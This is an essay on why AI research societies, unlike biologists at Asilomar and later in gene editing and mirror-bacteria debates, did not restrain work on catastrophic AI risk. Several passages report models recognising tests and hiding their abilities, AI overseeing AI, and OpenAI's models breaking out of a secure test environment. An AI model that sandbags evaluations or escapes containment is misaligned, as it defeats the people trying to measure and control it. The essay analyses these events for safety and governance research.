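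Singapore's government brought researchers together on 18 and 19 May 2026 for its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, the kind of scientific meeting that a research society might have held. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of the meeting and was published in July. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Russell, Bengio and Song sat on the steering committee, and Song also signed the July statement.

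The contributors divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. They added preparation as a separate subject after the first meeting in 2025 because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. AAAI's panel had asked what early signs might show that AI was escaping human control, and the Singapore contributors reported that some of these signs had appeared. Models could now undermine the tests meant to check them, for example by recognising a test and hiding their abilities. Companies were also using AI to oversee other AI, which made it harder for people to know whether the oversight worked.

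The contributors therefore gave priority to tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and to ways of checking oversight done by AI. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including human oversight and "interruptibility", the ability to stop an agent while it is running. The IEEE's committee had asked for much the same in 2016.

The Singapore document is a research agenda and does not call for a pause. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so more research will not help unless companies have stronger reasons to use the results. But Chinese companies and universities took part in the Singapore meeting, and they did not take part in the July statement. Any international system for slowing AI would need people in both countries who can agree on what to measure.

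The contributors took part as individuals, and none is listed under AAAI, the ACM or the IEEE. This is only weak evidence about the societies, because researchers usually give their employer as their affiliation, and Russell had just served on AAAI's panel. One contributor, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, is also listed under the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

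That association is newer and works only on AI safety, which the three societies treat as one subject among many. Russell became its first president, and it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. People who join it have usually already decided that AI safety matters, so it should be able to adopt a position on catastrophic risk more easily than the ACM or the IEEE could. For the same reason, its position would be weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

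## Which features of the two fields explain the difference

Molecular biologists went from a telephone call expressing concern to a moratorium on some of their own experiments in three years. AAAI began to examine the catastrophic risk claim about AI in 2008, and 18 years later none of the three societies appears to have asked researchers to postpone any work. The two fields differ in at least nine ways that might explain the difference in response.

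| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1975 | AI, 2008 to 2026 | What to expect if the feature matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the alarm | Colleagues in the same field | Mostly outsiders until about 2015, then insiders too | Researchers act on colleagues' warnings |
| Danger to the researchers | They would probably be infected first | Much the same as for everyone else | People act sooner to protect themselves |
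| Safeguard that lets work continue | Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | None that people trust against loss of control | Researchers accept rules that let them keep working |
| One funder able to enforce rules | The NIH, for most American academics | None, since companies pay for the largest models | Rules hold where money depends on them |
| Authority to convene | The National Academy of Sciences | AAAI's president, non-profits, governments | Fields act when somebody can call a meeting |
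| Size and concentration | Small, and the leaders knew one another | Very large, but few companies train the largest models | Small groups agree more easily |
| Commercial stakes | Small at first | Large, especially after 2015 | More money means less restraint |
| Threat of legislation | Strong by the time of Asilomar | Weak in 2009, strong by 2023 | Researchers regulate themselves to avoid a law |
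| Expectation of success | The method already worked | Decades of disappointment, then rapid progress | People prepare for success once they expect it |

Nearly every feature in the table favours action in biology and inaction in AI, so the table cannot show which ones mattered. Other cases can help, including episodes within AI and two later alarms in biology.

### Selman's and Grace's comparisons

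Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that met at Asilomar in 2009, gave two reasons at the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting why AI researchers could not simply copy the biologists. The biologists' experiments had posed an immediate risk to researchers and the population. Containment and other physical precautions, together with a ban on certain experiments, had dealt with much of that risk.

He thought AI researchers could agree to ban a specific product, such as autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because driverless cars and trading systems also need autonomy and face recognition already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the main one.

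Katja Grace, who later surveyed conference authors, made a longer comparison that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) drew on interviews with Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church to assess whether Asilomar was a true precedent for work on AI risk. She examined six features that made such work seem unlikely to succeed, which she chose after a conversation with a sceptical charity evaluator.

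Grace found a fairly close match on four of them:

- **Novelty.** The danger was new, although less so than AI's, since doctors already knew how to deal with dangerous microbes.
- **Complexity.** Assessing the danger took knowledge of several fields, some of which the participants probably lacked.
- **Feedback.** Researchers could not safely learn from their mistakes if one mistake might start an epidemic.
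- **Narrow remedies.** Most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real, apart from those that made laboratories safer in general.

The two fields differed on the other two features. Many leading biologists were worried, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also focused on near-term dangers. Grace was looking for action taken at least 15 years before the expected harm, but Baltimore told her that people at Asilomar had spent little time on dangers even five years away.

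Asilomar was therefore a poor precedent for asking AI researchers in 2009 to prepare for machines that nobody knew how to build. MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked Grace's conclusions. But MIRI had an obvious interest in finding an encouraging precedent, which makes the two mismatches more believable.

Both mismatches had shrunk by 2026. Chief scientists at leading AI companies had signed a public warning, and many forecasters expected very capable machines within a few years. Yet the employees who signed the July statement did not promise to defer any of their work, as the biologists had done together in 1974. This suggests that worry among prominent insiders and a near danger are not enough to make researchers defer work together.

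### Who raised the alarm and who was in danger

The response to recombinant DNA fits the idea that people listen to colleagues. Pollack was teaching the course where Mertz described her plan, and the signatories of the 1974 letter included the inventors of the new method. The history of AI partly fits the idea too, because AAAI's leaders took a more open position after Russell and other insiders joined outsiders in warning about the risk. But Turing, Wiener and Good were hardly outsiders when the field was young, and their warnings led to no organised response. Support from insiders may be necessary for a field to consider a warning, but it is clearly not enough to make the field halt its research.

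Insiders can, however, misjudge the risks of their own work. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Pollack said that he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if his own work had been at stake. The most useful person to raise an alarm may therefore be someone who understands the experiment but does not need it to go ahead. Pollack was roughly in that position with Berg's experiment, and a university professor such as Russell is in a similar position with the companies that train the largest models. The employees who signed in 2026 knew more about those models than Russell could, but they also had more to lose if the work stopped.

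Self-preservation explains less of the biologists' caution than one might expect, even though anyone working with a dangerous microbe would probably catch it first. Grace reports that biologists had become careless about laboratory safety before the alarm, as people arrived from other fields without any training in handling microorganisms. Their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. If fear of infection had been driving these researchers, they should already have been careful with the tumour viruses they worked with.

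The threat to researchers does not clearly separate the two fields either. An AI system that ended human control would affect the people who built it as well as everyone else. But AI research has no smaller accident of the same kind that would hurt researchers first, as a laboratory infection would. Unwanted model behavior in a test usually does not injure the programmer.

### A safeguard that lets the work go on

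Containment is a more plausible explanation. It let biologists who disagreed about the danger agree on precautions, and agreeing required little sacrifice because most of them could keep working. No AI researcher could offer a comparable compromise in 2009 or 2015. The IEEE's committee on superintelligence proposed secure test environments in 2016 but considered them only a second line of defence, and OpenAI's models broke out of one ten years later.

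AI researchers' own behaviour in 2015 supports a slightly different version of this explanation, that researchers will more readily restrict dangerous work if they can give it up without giving up the rest of their field. In January, the open letter that AAAI's president signed asked only for more research. In July, six former AAAI presidents signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Weapons have no equivalent of a sealed laboratory, but a weapon that selects its own targets is a recognisable product that researchers could give up separately. Selman had picked out the same example six months earlier. The comparison is imperfect because most signatories did not build weapons and so lost nothing by signing.

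A safeguard that makes agreement easier may still be a poor safeguard. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes from laboratories about once a month until new precautions halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. The precautions would have to cut the escape rate by a factor of 1,200 to make the average wait a century.

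Containment suits harms from which people can recover. Some of the harms biologists feared in 1974 were of that kind, but a new epidemic cancer might not have been, and the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers thought. The biologists could agree because they had this remedy, but that does not mean it would have kept them safe if the worst fears had been right. A safeguard that works most of the time would be worth even less against loss of control of a superintelligence, because one failure might be permanent.

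### Funders, conveners and the size of the field

Restraint did not depend entirely on a funder with the power to enforce rules. The NIH helped turn the Asilomar statement into lasting rules, but Grace points out that scientists had observed the earlier moratorium without any enforcement. She also found that companies, which the NIH could not compel, followed the later guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. Companies had more money to spend on safety and good commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. The researchers who broke the rules in the race for insulin worked at a university.

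In AI, the company that owns the computers can halt a training run in an afternoon, but AAAI cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. Unlike the NIH, each company controls only its own work and would itself bear the losses from any rule it enforced.

Several people and institutions in AI have been able to bring researchers together. Horvitz commissioned AAAI's panel, the Future of Life Institute held conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar, and Singapore's government convened Chinese and American researchers. None of these meetings produced rules, which suggests that a lack of authority to convene was not the main obstacle. The biologists also had the advantage that somebody was waiting for their conclusions. The NIH's committee met the day after their Asilomar conference ended and adopted the statement. Nobody had a similar use for the interim report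 that Horvitz and Selman wrote in 2009.

The size of the fields probably mattered too. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that voluntary agreement was easier in the 1970s because the field was small. Berg could gather many of its leading people at a meeting of about 150. AI Impacts emailed more than 18,000 people for the 2023 survey of conference authors, which covered only six publication venues.

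The number of organisations that can train the most capable models is small, perhaps smaller than the number of laboratories that could make recombinant DNA in 1974. If only numbers mattered, these organisations should find it easier to agree than the biologists did. They have not agreed, so rivalry and the difficulty of checking on each other must be major obstacles.

The legal scholar and biophysicist Dov Greenbaum draws a similar conclusion from a wider set of technologies. In *Scientific slop* (2026), he argues that restraint works only if people have a substitute, gain little by defecting, or depend on something that regulators can control at a single point. He considers restrictions on stem-cell tourism and nuclear proliferation only partly successful because they lacked these conditions, and he thinks AI has none of them.

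That argument is persuasive for his subject, the use of AI tools by geneticists worldwide. It applies less clearly to training the largest models, which requires huge data centres that only a few organisations can afford. A government could in principle control access to those data centres, but the societies could not, which is a good reason to expect less from them than from the NIH.

### Money and the threat of a law

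Commercial stakes clearly distinguish recombinant DNA research in 1974 from AI research in 2026. Few companies had an interest in recombinant DNA when Berg's committee wrote its letter. Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research, and he advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies become involved. AI researchers did not do this before companies became involved, and they may never have wanted to.

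Money does not explain AAAI's response in 2009. Nobody then expected to earn much from machines as capable as people, so Horvitz's panel could have recommended restraint without upsetting an industry, but it recommended research and reassurance instead. Seventeen years later, when companies had far more to lose, two of them delayed training at their own expense. Having more money at stake makes a lasting halt harder, but people with little to lose still won't halt unless they believe in the danger.

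The threat of legislation explains the biologists' recommendations at Asilomar better than their earlier call for a halt. Berg's committee asked for the halt before Congress had taken an interest. By the Asilomar meeting, the law had become a worry. Roger Dworkin, one of the lawyers who spoke there, had written to Berg asking to speak. According to Grace, his talk frightened the audience into producing recommendations.

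AI researchers had little reason to fear legislation in 2009, but they had reason to by 2023. That year, AAAI leaders and the ACM's policy committees each published advice for governments, but neither group proposed rules for AI research that could have made legislation unnecessary. Liability also gives researchers a much weaker reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent an ordinary accident, because a university might have to compensate an infected technician, but no court could compensate anyone for extinction.

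### Expectations of success and the boundaries of the field

The explanation based on researchers' expectations about their own work fits AI's history unusually well. In 2009 the field's slow progress made a dangerous machine seem remote. Selman and others reconsidered when machines began to see and hear, and the companies' warnings became much plainer when their own models began to write most of the companies' code. The biologists showed no more foresight than the AI researchers. Baltimore knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient method of joining DNA. Biologists responded quickly once that method worked, whereas critics wanted AI researchers to respond to a success that might never come.

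Samuel is an exception, since his checkers program was a famous success and he still dismissed the danger. Evidently, success in a narrow task does not lead everyone to expect success in general. But AI researchers had another reason to be wary of grand forecasts, because they had lost funding and respect over earlier promises during the field's "winters".

One way researchers protect that respect is through "boundary-work", Gieryn's (1983) term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* for scientists' efforts to improve their public image by contrasting science with something else. He expected it when scientists want to expand into areas claimed by others, exclude rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudoscientists, or protect their independence by blaming outsiders for the consequences of their research.

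Gieryn gives the example of George Combe, who championed phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenology was the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. Anatomists objected that Combe relied on popular opinion and could not name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on the theory. Combe replied that the experts could not judge fairly because most had already expressed their contempt. He failed to get a university chair or a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Scientists took some of phrenology's ideas into the respectable study of the brain, but they did not accept Combe as a colleague.

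The AAAI panel's interim report of 2009 shows a similar pattern. Its chairs attributed the fear of catastrophe to "lay people", yet the panellists wanted research on verification, which the worried outsiders also wanted. AI researchers could adopt the useful part of the idea while distancing themselves from the people associated with it.

This does not show that the panel was wrong. The anatomists were right about phrenology, and Gieryn warned against treating scientists' descriptions of science as just tricks to serve their interests. The biologists at Asilomar also drew boundaries, by leaving weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. But the hazard stayed on the agenda because the people worried about it were already respected biologists.

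Boundary-work also has a weakness as an explanation, because a sociologist can use it to explain both why a field excluded an idea and why the field claimed the same idea as its own. It describes how AI researchers distanced themselves from catastrophic risk claims in 2009 better than it predicts when they would stop.

### The separate culture of AI safety research

People worried about catastrophe also set themselves apart. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. Its members used web forums to meet and to read and discuss research. They also gave one another career advice, made forecasts and ran prize competitions. A student could go from a reading group to a job in AI safety without attending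 an AAAI conference.

This freed the community to study an idea that respectable AI researchers avoided. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the community also lost some of academia's strengths. One that mattered here was review by people who did not already share its assumptions. AAAI's members had fewer chances to hear the best arguments for catastrophic risk, and the people making those arguments had less need to persuade them.

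The publication record still shows the separation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI ethics and AI safety. Its 1,770 ethics papers come from two conferences, one run by the ACM and the other run jointly by the ACM and AAAI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the publications of 35 laboratories and various individuals. The societies had established regular conferences for work on bias and other near-term risks years earlier, while safety researchers had mostly published elsewhere.

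Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method exaggerates the gap a little. It chooses papers by venue, so everything at an ethics conference counts as ethics, although the AAAI/ACM conference has also published work on races to build powerful AI. They also found considerable overlap, because both groups worry about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance.

On the simplest definition, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most work on bias. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their field. If safety researchers define their field more narrowly, AAAI's earlier reluctance only partly explains the separation.

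### Why AAAI's leaders moved when AAAI did not

Together, several of these features form an institutional explanation. The biologists had an academy and a funder that could turn worry into rules, while AAAI had a magazine, a conference and no authority over anyone's research. But this cannot explain why AAAI's leaders changed their position between 2009 and 2015, because AAAI's structure hardly changed in that time. It still had an elected president and council, and no control over funding.

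Two other things did change. The technology improved, and the people giving the warning gained standing as Russell and other insiders joined them. These changes are hard to separate, since Russell and others may have spoken up partly because of the progress. Selman emphasised the technology, but Horvitz and Dietterich still called progress slow in October 2015, so who gave the warning probably mattered more to those two.

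A defender of the institutional explanation could reply that the leaders mainly changed their recommendations. They dropped the plan to reassure the public and asked for deeper study, but AAAI adopted no rule. Technical progress and better messengers can explain the new recommendations, while the lack of authority explains why so little followed from them. That seems to me too simple an account of the IEEE, because authority leads to action only if someone wants to use it. The IEEE has formal procedures for writing standards, but it still published its book without the chapter on superintelligence.

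### Human gene editing

Biology's later alarms help show whether the pattern of 1974 depended on the special circumstances of recombinant DNA. One began with CRISPR–Cas9, a tool that uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting protein to a chosen place in a cell's DNA. It made editing DNA much cheaper and easier, as the enzyme EcoRI had done for joining DNA. The greatest worry was editing human embryos, because their descendants would inherit the changes.

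Eighteen people, mostly biologists, met in Napa, California, in January 2015, the same month as the AI meeting in Puerto Rico. By April, two groups of scientists had called in *Nature* and *Science* for a voluntary halt to human germline editing in the clinic, and almost 500 people attended a summit that December. Guttinger gives this account in *Trust in Science* (2017) and regards Asilomar as the model for these efforts.

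The speed fits the idea that insiders act when a method already works, but not the idea that they act to protect themselves, since the danger was to future children. Containment does not explain the halt either. Guttinger argues that a temporary ban on a risky activity works only if researchers can study the danger separately from the activity. When airlines banned electronic devices during take-off, for example, engineers could test the devices in aircraft without passengers. The biologists of the 1970s could similarly study altered bacteria inside a laboratory. Inherited edits cannot be studied separately in this way because an organism keeps developing, so nobody can learn how an edited person fares at 50 without first creating that person.

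Scientists could therefore call for a halt without having a safeguard, but they had no safe way to find out when to lift it. AI developers partly share this problem, because although they can test a model before release, a very capable one may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke the halt. In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit, he announced that he had implanted edited embryos and that twin girls had been born. China changed its law and he served three years in prison, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). The case shows how much the success of 1974 depended on everyone complying. It also shows the limits of a funder's power. *Governing with public engagement* (Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues, 2024) explains that Congress has since 2015 renewed a rule each year that essentially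 prohibits federal money for research on inherited edits, but that such a rule cannot stop a private company.

Membership societies were much more prominent this time. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy joined an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, in calling for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence that editing was safe and the small number of cases in which anyone would need it. The call had no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, but it shows that a professional society can ask for a halt.

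The industry group that signed had a commercial reason to support restraint. Its members develop treatments, including ones that edit a patient's cells without changing what the patient's children inherit, and a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in those treatments. The companies could support restraint without stopping their own products, whereas an AI company asking for a pause usually has to include its own best product.

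When commercial interest in edited babies grew later that year, the three groups repeated their call. According to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they asked funders, journal editors and scientific societies to deny recognition to anyone working outside the established rules. AAAI, the ACM and the IEEE could use their control over publication in the same way, if they agreed on what to refuse. Commercial interest in edited babies has continued, and *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, September 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

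### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a harder test, because nobody has made any. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic cell built from the opposite forms. Immune defences that recognise molecules by shape might miss it, and so might the organisms that normally eat bacteria.

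On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror cells and published a 299-page report on the dangers, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that they did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

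The warning about mirror organisms counts against both parts of Selman's contrast as a general rule, because the danger was not immediate and containment was not a ready remedy. ZME Science quotes the scientists' conclusion that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", should not exist. Grace found no preparation for distant risks at Asilomar, but half a century later biologists were willing to act before the technology arrived.

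Other features explain the difference better. The warning came from insiders in a small field, and no industry depended on making mirror bacteria. Funders could also refuse to support the work, and ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have done so. Scientists could also separate the dangerous research from the useful research fairly clearly, so they had to give up very little. In February 2026, the World Health Organization accepted continued work on useful mirror molecules but wanted limits on mirror organisms that can reproduce, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

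As in the 1970s, individual scientists also gave the warning first, and larger institutions then took it up. The immunologists' society AAI (2025) publicised its members' part in the call. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which might lead to stronger government action.

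Biologists have not always acted so quickly. According to BBC Science Focus, scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, 32 years before the call for a halt. That delay is closer to AI's record than to the three years between Pollack's telephone call and the moratorium, so I doubt that biologists simply have a more responsible culture than computer scientists.

In the biological cases, the best explanation seems to be that researchers could identify a particular act and give it up with little sacrifice. They could postpone experiments that combined certain DNA, avoid making heritable edits, or make mirror molecules without making mirror cells. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons shows that AI researchers could respond in a similar way. Superintelligence is harder to single out because it is hard to distinguish from an improved version of the AI systems people want. A training run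 might produce a better assistant or a system that nobody can control, and its developers may not know which until they have run it.

### The limits of comparing two fields

Four cases are far too few to measure the effect of any one of the nine features. If each feature is either present or absent, they can combine in 512 ways, and recombinant DNA, AI, gene editing and mirror bacteria are only four of those combinations. Other explanations could fit the original two cases, recombinant DNA and AI, just as easily. One is the political mood of American universities during the Vietnam War, which Grace lists among the influences on the biologists.

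The cases are also not independent. Baltimore helped organise Asilomar and co-wrote one of the 2015 calls on gene editing, and the later biologists knew that the earlier moratorium had won public trust. They may have acted because they had a respected example to follow, regardless of the features of their field. AAAI's panel had the same example and also met at Asilomar, but its chairs decided that the parallel was only symbolic.

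The sample also favors famous cases. People study Asilomar because scientists stopped work and held a memorable meeting. When colleagues sensibly ignore an alarm, there is usually no conference for historians to write about. Changes within one field are better evidence because more stays the same, so the two letters of 2015 deserve more weight than another row in the table. But even those letters differed in their wording and in how much was asked of the people who signed.

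### Whether the biologists were right to worry

The comparison can also seem to favour the people who misjudged the risk. Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so the biologists who opposed the Asilomar agreement estimated the danger more accurately. A field deserves no credit for being open to a risk that does not exist. If the danger from AI is also tiny, AAAI's sceptics of 2009 were right, and the societies showed good judgement in not asking for a halt.

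False alarms can do harm beyond the delay. Baltimore told Grace that worry about weapons made with recombinant DNA had probably reduced concern about natural germs, which he still considered more promising as weapons. Critics of catastrophic risk claims about AI similarly fear that these claims distract people from harm that is already happening.

It is unfair to judge a precaution only by what people learned later. MIRI summarised Grace's finding that experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known better. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, which is ample reason to postpone a few types of experiment for seven months. At one chance in a billion, the expected toll would be a thousandth of a death, and the delay would not have been worthwhile. Nobody in 1974 could say which probability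 was closer to the truth. The threat from mirror bacteria is similarly uncertain, and *Biological risk from the mirror world* acknowledges that it might prove much smaller than predicted, or nonexistent.

The biologists had an advantage over AAAI's panel because other people could check their reasoning and argue for relaxing the rules. The panel may have had a good estimate of the danger from AI in 2009, but it never published its reasons.
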